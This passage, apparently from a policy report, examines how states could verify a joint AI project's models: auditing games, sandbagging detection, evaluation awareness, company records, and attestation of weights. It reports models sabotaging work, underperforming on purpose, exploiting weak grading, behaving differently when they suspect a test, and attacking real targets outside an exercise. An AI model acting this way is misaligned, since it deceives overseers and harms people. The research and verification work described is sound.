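Two other approaches are less demanding. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a small, fixed set of examples can expose a hidden behaviour even when the auditor does not know what triggers it, but it does not compare the method with others. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* examines what fine-tuning changed in a model. One of its methods did much better than earlier tools on the AuditBench models trained on documents, but hardly helped on those trained on conversations.

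### Saboteurs that did not hide

The simplest case is a model that misbehaves openly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade an audit. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations with the three saboteurs and two harmless models, and a human auditor then had two hours to tell them apart.

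The auditor identified all five correctly. The automated tester's summaries and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The tester had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but these examples were hard to find among thousands of conversations in which all the models behaved somewhat erratically. The auditor found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. Outer-tier states therefore have a reason to insist on full transcripts of the project's internal tests, since summaries might leave out the most important results.

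The evidence in this audit came from the models' behaviour, including their written reasoning, which is encouraging for states that receive only black-box access. But the saboteurs misbehaved mostly on tasks that resembled Anthropic's internal work, which foreign scientists would know less well than the auditor, an Anthropic researcher who audits models before real releases. Treutlein and colleagues expected the saboteurs to be hard to distinguish from harmless models without such realistic tasks. To build them, outsiders would need to know how the project uses its models internally, including the tools and instructions it gives them.

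### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is harder to detect than open sabotage, because a weak answer looks the same whether or not the model could have done better. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. The auditors received five models, two that were sandbagging and three that were harmless.

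One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on most tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The organisers had also given two of the harmless models odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages mid-reasoning, to confuse the auditors.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could use the models' weights and read their activations, but they could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and recommended only Cedar for deployment, though deception probes had correctly flagged it on many tasks. The probes also gave false alarms on the models with odd habits, and the auditors did not trust the probes enough to use their results.

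The second phase added 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. After the auditors trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, its scores rose sharply and their confidence that it was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%. Even so, they classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time before training any model on the hacking challenges, and they became less sure about Oak, which they had previously judged correctly. Later analysis showed that the same method would probably have caught Oak.

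The poor score of two out of five measures how well the auditors could tell sandbaggers from harmless models. A state has an easier task if it only wants to know how dangerous a model is, because it needs to find the model's true ability but not the reason for a low score. Fine-tuning on one correct example from the test in question was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, which confused the auditors but would not matter to a state that only wanted an upper limit on the risk.

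The training example has to come from a task on which the model is underperforming. Training on tasks where a model was already performing at its full ability did not work, and neither did training it to stop refusing requests. The examples in the game came from Claude Opus 4.1, which was stronger than any of the models under test. An outer-tier state would have no model stronger than the project's, so it would need human specialists to write correct answers to, say, difficult questions about pathogens. It would need very few answers, but not every state employs people who could write them.

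Other white-box methods have added little to this. Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on with AISI's two sandbaggers. 33% of responses described sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that were not sandbagging, but the add-on did not identify what either sandbagger was doing. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes a way to unlock hidden abilities by altering a model's internal state as it runs. By the paper's own account, this requires access to the weights, and anyone with that access can already bring out the abilities by fine-tuning.

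### What planted flaws can show

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they can check whether an auditing method finds it. If the method misses it, a clean result from the same method on another model deserves little confidence. The failures of black-box questioning in these games therefore matter even if real flaws arise in other ways.

The successes are harder to generalise. AuditBench's models acquired their behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave a small and recognisable change in a model's internals. A flaw that developed gradually throughout training could be more diffuse and harder to find. Shenoy and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the hidden behaviour was already present in the model from which they built their add-on. The rate at which the add-on reported the behaviour fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. Outer-tier scientists would often be in the same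 position, because they would have no earlier copy of the project's model that they knew to be sound.

Some natural flaws could also be easier to find than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about it, whereas a model that decides to underperform might reveal its plan in its written reasoning. But such a model might also resist fine-tuning better than Cedar and Oak did, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

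The games also make the auditor's job easier than a state's would be. AuditBench's investigator knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and could make ten guesses, which a judge compared with the right answer. A state would have no judge to check its guesses, and might be auditing a model with no flaw. Only the saboteur and sandbagging games included harmless models, and the sandbagging auditors initially suspected every harmless model. A false accusation could put a state's access at risk if that access depends on the project's goodwill.

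There is little evidence from flaws that nobody planted, but one case is useful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA and found that the model seemed fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led them to the cause, which was training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. An auditor with only the NLA would have had a plausible theory but could not have confirmed it by checking the training data.

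Planted flaws are the right comparison for the risk that an inner-tier government secretly trains the project's model to favour its own interests. The people responsible would have strong reason to train the model to evade the usual audits, so the poor results on secret loyalties and on the hardest AuditBench models apply quite directly.

### What to ask for first

The state should first request wider black-box access, which is the easiest right to obtain. This access should let it use raw text completion, control the beginning of the model's replies and have the model write the user's messages. AuditBench's best results depended on these, and an ordinary chat service may offer none of them. The state also needs to run large numbers of automated prompts and to know enough about how the project uses its models internally to write realistic tests.

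The right to fine-tune is the one most worth bargaining for. In AISI's game, fine-tuning recovered abilities that 160 hours of other work had failed to reveal. States also need enough time to cover every important task, since the auditors missed Oak for lack of time. Permission to fine-tune only on examples that the project supplies would be much less useful, because the project could leave out the task on which its model was underperforming.

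The right to search the training data should come next. The project would probably refuse to hand over a copy, because it would reveal much about how to build the model. It could instead let scientists run searches and their own monitoring programs on its servers, and release only the flagged passages. Anthropic's rerun of its own game showed why the search should cover the early training data as well as the later stages.

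If the state has to choose, it can leave activations and other internals for last, because they have added the least on average and require specialists whom most states don't have. If the project refuses any access to its training data, however, the state should give internals higher priority and ask for the right to have an NLA trained on the project's servers. An NLA is the only tool so far that has more than occasionally found the hidden objective in Anthropic's game without the training data.

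## What stays unknown even with full access to the model?

Even with every right described so far, from fine-tuning the model to searching its training data, a state could be unable to show that the project is safe. A model may behave well because it has recognised a test, and nobody can reliably distinguish this from good behaviour in general. A well-behaved model can also come from a badly run project, one that does not monitor its AI agents or is already training a more dangerous model. The evidence on both problems comes from tests and reviews of company models.

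### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. A model may consider this possibility without believing it, and believing it may not change how the model behaves, but testers can no longer assume that the model takes their scenario for real. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same findings, adds that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

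Other developers' models show the same trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The reasoning of one of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional.

A small experiment suggests how much this can distort a result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a "honeypot", a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

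The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. Across a whole benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, and the next-best model, Opus 5.5, about 30%. But when the author tried a standard programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them. Overall, it seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. If a state's scientists had run only the honeypots, they would have reported a large improvement in honesty.

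### What a clean result is worth

Suppose scientists start with a probability *p* that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that a model with the tendency passes their tests with probability *m*. If a harmless model always passes, then a model that passes has the tendency with probability *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* at 10%, passing a test that catches 70% of dangerous models (*m* = 0.3) lowers the probability that a model is dangerous to about 3%. If the models recognise most tests and the scientists catch only 10% of the dangerous ones, a pass lowers it to 9%. If the dangerous models recognise every test and hide perfectly, it stays at 10%. Running more tests of the same kind helps less than it seems, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the next.

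Bad results lose much less of their value as evidence than good results do. In July 2026, during a hacking test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, which might seem to excuse its actions.

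Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model's reasons for thinking the people were simulated were invalid. The model frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, regardless of any reasoning by the model about simulations.

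Even evaluators with much more experience than most states find good results hard to interpret. AISI and Anthropic both found that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in the recreated situation. They disagreed about whether this was because of training or because the models had detected the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

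The same doubt applies to some earlier figures from UK AISI, which tested whether models would sabotage safety research. None did so unprompted. When the test began with sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never. AISI qualified these results because evaluation awareness was rising. The zero for Opus 4.7 may reflect a real improvement, but the number alone is not enough to establish that.

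### What interpretability adds so far

A model's written reasoning is a poor measure of its evaluation awareness. When Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model recognised a test in roughly 29% of its main behavioural tests, although the written reasoning did not mention it. Counting the model's remarks about tests can also mislead. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety report on the model, reports that such remarks were about 30% more common than with Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed the rise mostly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them. Apollo Research (2026) points out that more capable models will probably also be better at concealing their awareness.

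Scientists can use internal signs that a model suspects it is being tested to decide which clean results to discount. They could set aside every test in which the signal appeared and rely on the rest, but only if they trusted their probe to detect all forms of suspicion. If the signal appeared in nearly every test, few results would be left.

With white-box access, scientists could suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and see whether it then behaves worse. A large change would show that the original result was unreliable. No change would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might also represent its suspicion in some other way. Altering activations can also create new problems, as in AuditBench, where honesty steering produced false confessions.

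More realistic tests, such as replays of real tasks from the project's internal work, would give the model fewer clues that the situation was artificial. Outer-tier scientists would need the project's records to build these tests.

### Can behavioural tests verify what governments ask for?

In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu base a general argument about AI law on these difficulties. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and argue that these increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping control and has only limited capacity for catastrophic harm. Evaluators mostly supply observations of what models do in tests. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it, so evaluators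 cannot use the record to show that the objective is absent.

The paper uses a five-step scale of access: behavioural, documentation, grey-box, white-box and embedded with the state. An "audit gap" exists where the evidence an instrument accepts depends on a higher level of access than independent evaluators can routinely get. According to the paper, structured access could close the gap in the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, but not yet in California's SB 53, whose claims about catastrophic risk depend on access that evaluators do not have at any scale. Each of the seven main instruments had a gap for at least one of its claims.

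Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a capability exists and for measuring bias or robustness. They object to using these tests to support claims of absence, and the core of that argument is sound. But it describes the extreme case in which a model conceals its objective perfectly, or *m* = 1 in the calculation above. Real models have often given themselves away, as the saboteurs did in Anthropic's audit and Mythos 5 did in AISI's test. A clean result from a method that has caught similar flaws still lowers the odds of a problem, which may be enough for some decisions.

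One reply to the paper is that aviation and medicine also rely on tests that only bound the probability of failure. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics and chemistry limit how aircraft and drugs can fail, while nobody knows the corresponding limits for frontier AI. This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of a model's risk, whether they come from tests or from the model's internals.

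Their case for evidence from the model's internals is less convincing. They cite the auditing game by Marks's group, but the winning teams also had the training data. They also cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, such a probe would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive response it caught. It is also unclear whether a probe built from known kinds of deception would recognise a new kind.

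The paper's remedy is a pilot in which a developer makes a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer would support the claim with three kinds of evidence:

- a probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for a refusal, with a score of at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect
- an experiment that identifies the components on which the refusal depends
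- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training and not before

An independent evaluator would reproduce all three inside a secure enclave and publish the results, whether or not the claim held up. The thresholds would be set in advance, and neither side could lower them.

Agreement between the three would be stronger evidence than any one of them, since a developer would find it harder to game all three. Model size is a practical obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small experiments of this kind are feasible on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but call the full procedure aspirational for models above 405 billion.

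The more serious limitation is that the pilot covers only claims that an evaluator can check against a set of examples. An evaluator cannot check "This model has no hidden objectives" that way, so the pilot could succeed completely and still leave the paper's central problem unsolved. Seth and Sankarapu partly concede this, since they would have governments ask for narrower claims if evidence from the model's internals cannot be reproduced.

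A treaty should start from those narrower claims. Scientists can measure a model's dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it, so the treaty could require the project to let them do that. Requiring proof that the model has no hidden aims would make them certify something nobody knows how to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a similar worry about the industry's enthusiasm for auditors, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned in training to game it.

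### A safe model in an unsafe project

A state that cannot establish whether a model has hidden aims can still ask whether the project's safeguards would contain a model that had them. Seth and Sankarapu treat this as a separate kind of assurance, which lasts only as long as the safeguards hold. The safeguards need continual checking because AISI finds that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than it expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

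Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows that much of a safety argument can lie outside the model. Some of its claims are about the models themselves, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others depend on how the company monitors agents, protects the weights, reviews code and decides whether a model is ready for internal use. The report treats catastrophic harm as less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. On 15 July, the date the report covers, Anthropic's most capable model was "Model 2", an internal model slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. A state with complete access to Mythos 5 would have learned little about Model 2.

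METR has therefore begun to assess whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 that examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a company more promising than an assessment of each model at release.

The clearest example of what company records can add is METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and did not test any models for the review. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling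 out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The unedited internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was light, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Even a much more expensive study with full access to the model would not have produced the reviewers' finding, because it concerned the people and systems monitoring the model.

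A judgement that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also doesn't show that the next model will be safe. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a companion study estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. At the central estimate, a state that tested a model and returned a year later would have missed as much progress as Anthropic used to make in two years.

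Some problems arise from ordinary mistakes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several that Anthropic disclosed in August. The company had exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable. It had also trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had not monitored unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. Scientists studying the model might eventually detect the effects of the training errors, but they could not learn from the model that the agents had gone unmonitored.

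### The records a state would need

An outer-tier state that wanted to judge the project as well as its models would need at least the following records.

| Record | What it would help the state judge |
|---|---|
| A register of all models, including internal ones and those in training, with test results and dates of first use | Whether outside scientists have examined the most capable model |
| Logs of internal use, with agents' tasks and permissions | How much damage a misaligned model could do before release |
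| The share of activity under monitoring, results of tests with planted misbehaviour, and unedited examples of failures | Whether the project would notice misbehaviour in time |
| Reports of incidents and near misses, with the original transcripts | How models behave outside tests |
| A training history that includes errors and any scoring of written reasoning | Whether training may have taught a model to hide problems |
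| Security test results, and logs of who opened or copied the weights | Whether a thief, an employee or the model itself could remove them |
| Reviews before internal use, including dissenting opinions and the conditions for stopping | Whether the project follows its own rules |
| Data on computing, staffing, benchmark scores and the use of AI in research | How soon a new model could overturn the assessment |

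Researchers can also use such records to answer questions about a model that tests leave open. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before release, the model did so well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks that METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the results. METR concluded that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend, partly because Anthropic had shared a small amount of further evidence.

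Summaries can also contain unintended errors, which is another reason to ask for the original records. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed staff about their use of its model. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and also that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence outside the report. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

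A search can also miss incidents without anyone intending to hide them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth in August, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Staff discovered the missing set while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An outer-tier state should therefore have the right to specify the search, or to run its own on the project's servers, in addition to receiving a list of incidents.

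One company has given outsiders this kind of access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving a six-person METR team nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic has no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis. This is far more than the routine access of 2024 and 2025 that Seth and Sankarapu used to measure the audit gap.

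Publishing the evidence is harder. For the companion study on the pace of research, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on computing, headcount and AI use. They could state their main conclusions freely, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. A joint project would have the same motive for secrecy, so an outer-tier state should secure that right before its scientists see any records.

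## How could a state know that it was shown the real model?

A scientist who tests a model remotely sees only the answers that come back. The project runs the computers, so it could substitute a safer model, alter the results, or change the model after the tests. Several techniques can help show that the tested model is the same as the one in use, but none can show that the project presented the right model in the first place.

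Most research on this problem concerns companies that sell access to AI models. Governments have faced similar problems with nuclear warheads and telephone networks, and an outer-tier state should expect many of the same difficulties.

### How a project could substitute a model

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider that advertises one model and answers with another. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family or a fine-tuned variant of the advertised one. A company would usually do this to save money, and may sometimes do it without knowing it.

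A joint project that substituted another model would do so to pass a test, and a fine-tuned variant of the real model would suit that purpose best. The project could train a copy to do badly on questions about pathogens and leave everything else nearly unchanged. It could also keep the real weights and add a hidden instruction or a filter that changed the answers scientists saw.

### A fingerprint of the weights

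A project could commit itself to one exact model by publishing a cryptographic hash of its weights before a test. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, in this case the file of weights. Changing a single number in the file produces a different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, or to work out the weights from the hash.

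If the hashes match, the file hashed in June is the same as the one hashed in March. But a hash does not show that the model answering questions was loaded from that file, because a dishonest project could hash one file and run another.

A hash also cannot distinguish a trivial change from a serious one. If the project compresses the weights to run the model with less computing power, the hash changes as completely as if the project had replaced the model. Instructions, filters and settings each need their own hash. Hashing is mature and available in standard software libraries, and a project could adopt it immediately.

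### Hardware that attests to what it ran

A secure enclave can link the file to the running model. The enclave encrypts its memory so that the computer's owner cannot read or interfere with it. The chip also measures the software loaded in the enclave and signs the measurement with a secret key that cannot be extracted. A scientist in another country can then check the signature and compare the measurement with the expected value, in a process called remote attestation.

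In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that ran three standard benchmarks on a small version of Llama 3.1. The model's owner sent encrypted weights to the enclave, and the auditor sent encrypted questions. The enclave then signed a statement that linked the score to hashes of the weights and questions. Neither side had to show its material to the other, so a state using this method could keep its test questions secret.

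The prototype was slow and expensive because its enclave ran on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 a second at $0.12 for a graphics chip (GPU) without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on suitable GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold.

Size was a harder problem, because a frontier model would need several GPUs and, by their account, these enclaves could not extend across more than one in mid-2025. They had to compress even their small model, which then scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. A state testing for dangerous abilities should be wary of a compressed copy, since compression could make the model look less capable than it is.

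The state also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which would probably be a company from an inner-tier country. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Repeating the test on several manufacturers' hardware would let each state choose which result to believe, but the project would have good reason to refuse, because one broken enclave would be enough to leak the weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

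A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that weights with a particular hash produced a particular answer to a particular question. The state would check the proof mathematically and would not have to trust a chip manufacturer.

The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is the computation they require. Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower than their own method. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs would probably have to become more efficient on large computations before developers could use them reliably at scale.

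A state might not need many proofs. Suppose the project first commits to all its answers, and the state then chooses at random which ones the project must prove came from the real model. If a substitute model wrote a tenth of the answers, the chance that 30 proofs would expose it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the substitute wrote only one answer in a thousand, the chance would fall to 3%. The state should therefore request proofs for some of its most important questions and sample the rest at random.

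Even a perfect proof would apply only to the weights the project had committed to. It would not show that they belonged to the project's most capable model, or that the project used them for anything except the test.

### Random re-testing

Re-testing requires no special hardware. Scientists send questions to the deployed model at unpredictable times and check whether its answers are consistent with those of the model they examined earlier. Since a model's wording varies from run to run, they have to compare many answers statistically.

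It is difficult for a state to know whether it was shown the real model, because even honest providers run the same model in different ways. They may change its default instructions or its temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. A dishonest provider could also substitute another model for only some requests, which no single answer would reveal.

*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this situation. It measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, compared with a typical answer from that model. Honest changes of settings make all the answers more or less improbable together, while a substitute produces individual answers that remain unusual at any temperature. According to the paper, other tests that allowed for the same honest variation could not detect a substitute that answered about 20 of 200 requests.

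Such tests need the claimed model's probabilities. Auditors of open models can calculate these from the weights. An outer-tier state would not have the weights, so it would need the project to keep a reference copy of the model sealed in an enclave and let the state score answers against it.

The project might also recognise the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot specially constructed queries and send them to the genuine model. Questions about pathogens are easy to spot, and a harmless-looking variant would differ most from the real model on these questions. The state could hide them among ordinary requests from accounts that the project does not associate with it. That would not work for internal models, which have no ordinary outside users.

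### A protocol, and where it can fail

Suppose an outer-tier state wants to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and whether the project later deploys that same model. The following steps adapt Schnabl and colleagues' design and add an unannounced check.

1. **Commit.** The project hashes the weights, instructions, filters and settings, and publishes the hashes in a log that nobody can edit unnoticed. Several states keep copies.
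2. **Agree on the test.** The two sides settle the test program and the scoring rules. The state keeps its questions secret but publishes their hash, so that it cannot change them afterwards.
3. **Check the machine.** An enclave starts from software that both sides have inspected. The state verifies the chip's signature and measurement.
4. **Load.** The project sends in the encrypted weights and the state sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave hashes both and stops if either hash differs from the log.
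5. **Run.** The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the model, the questions and the result. The statement goes into the log.
6. **Deploy.** Each enclave that serves the model checks the hashes before it starts, and attaches a signed statement to every answer.
7. **Check again.** The state sends questions at unannounced times, verifies the statements and repeats part of the original test. If the project changes the weights, it has to start again from the first step.

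The most serious failure can occur at the first step. If the project commits to a decoy, every later step will only confirm that the decoy has not changed. This is less of a danger for a public product, since the project would have to sell the decoy too, but it is a serious danger for internal models, because the project could use the real ones on machines outside the protocol. Attesting one machine provides no evidence about any other, so the state would still need the register of models and the records of computing use.

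Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the model themselves. They would pick a server without notice, from those the project's own researchers were using, and have its enclave hash the loaded weights. The project could not easily keep a decoy on every server, because its researchers would then have to work with the weaker model. This check would require an enclave on every server, and no frontier developer is known to have set that up.

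Another weakness of Schnabl and colleagues' design is that the enclave releases only a single overall score. The audit of Anthropic's saboteurs showed why a state would want the transcripts too. But transcripts from a test about biological weapons could contain dangerous instructions, so the state's scientists might have to read them in a secure room on the project's premises.

The design also assumes that the two sides agree on the test beforehand, but a good investigator changes the questions in response to the answers. The state could log each new question, but inspectors could repeat the test later only if the project kept its old models available to them.

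Even if every step of the protocol works, the same weights can behave differently once the project connects them to new tools or gives them more permissions. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently during it. The protocol is better at catching careless mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version or mixing up two sets of results, and these may well be more common than deliberate fraud.

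### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They must confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead without learning how to build one. In 2007, Britain and Norway began to practise this together, the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had collaborated on such research.

*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes an exercise held in Norway in June 2009. The countries swapped roles, so Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state that had promised to dismantle its ten remaining bombs, and the British played inspectors from "Luvania" who followed one bomb through the process. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

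The inspectors could not see the radiation measurements. A jointly designed device called an information barrier compared each measurement with the expected signature, showed a green or red light, and deleted the data. Before the device was used, inspectors could ask the host to replace any of its modules and could take the originals away to check for tampering. They also applied a glitter adhesive to the seals. Its random pattern was almost impossible to copy, so they could photograph it and compare it later.

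The device showed green all four times. The inspectors had high confidence that the same object had passed through the whole process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had given away no secrets. But no measurement could confirm that the object was one of Torland's bombs. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem", and the first step of the AI protocol has the same flaw. To compensate, the inspectors asked for documents about the bomb's history, but these had limited value unless measurements supported them.

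The exercise also exposed practical faults. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and covers that hid sensitive tools could also have hidden stolen material. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, and some took measurements unsupervised. Identifying a model by its hash avoids the problem with the seals, but a project could still, like Torland, underestimate how many staff it needs to supervise visiting scientists.

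In December 2010 the countries held another exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, with Norway as the inspector. This time the hosts were told to put security first and only respond to requests. According to the two countries' report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors received no plans of the building and could not learn how the containers were made. They could not rule out that the host might fake the measurements, and they left without a workable inspection strategy. Both exercises protected the host's secrets, but the inspectors learned much less from the second.

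The two governments concluded that inspectors need confidence, which comes from evidence, and should not mistake it for trust based on beliefs about the other side's motives. Scientists who spend years working alongside a project's staff could easily confuse the two. Confidence can also be fragile, a point FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* makes about a separate American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011.

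In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge protocol that compares a warhead with a reference warhead. *ZKPs* (2020) explains that the host prepares films carrying the negative image of the object and seals them in boxes. Radiation passing through the object then adds the positive image. If the two images match, the film turns uniformly grey and reveals nothing about the design. A dishonest host might prepare a film to suit a fake, but the inspector decides at random which film goes with which object. A host who cheats therefore has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round, and less than one in a thousand after ten independent rounds.

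This protocol is much better than a green light at showing that two objects are identical, but it still depends on the reference warhead being genuine. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) demonstrated a related method experimentally and stresses that both sides must keep joint custody of a genuine reference object. Better cryptography will not solve this initialization problem for AI either, so the state needs a trustworthy way to choose the reference model, such as picking a server without notice.

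### Matching Huawei's code to its equipment

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed its work. Its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. An outside firm audited its independence every year from 2014.

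The centre's inspectors could read Huawei's source code, the instructions that programmers write, but telephone networks run binaries, which software tools build from source code. To show that the binaries matched the code they had read, the inspectors had to build the product themselves and compare the result with Huawei's version, a check known as binary equivalence.

The inspectors first tried in 2011 and failed because Huawei's delivery team had been sending only part of the code. HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) records that Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it from 2017. The inspectors then matched one product, but British operators could not install that version because it was incompatible with their other software.

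Attempts to match more products exposed deeper problems. Some of Huawei's tools could produce different binaries from the same code, and the build environments contained leftovers from earlier work. In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that it could not be confident that the inspected code was the code running in British networks, and it offered only "limited assurance" about the equipment. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

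By the end of 2019, after eight years of work with a mostly cooperative Huawei, the inspectors had matched eight builds. Each match still required a special project because Huawei's engineering process did not produce matching builds routinely. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four operators, and the inspectors had to analyse each version separately.

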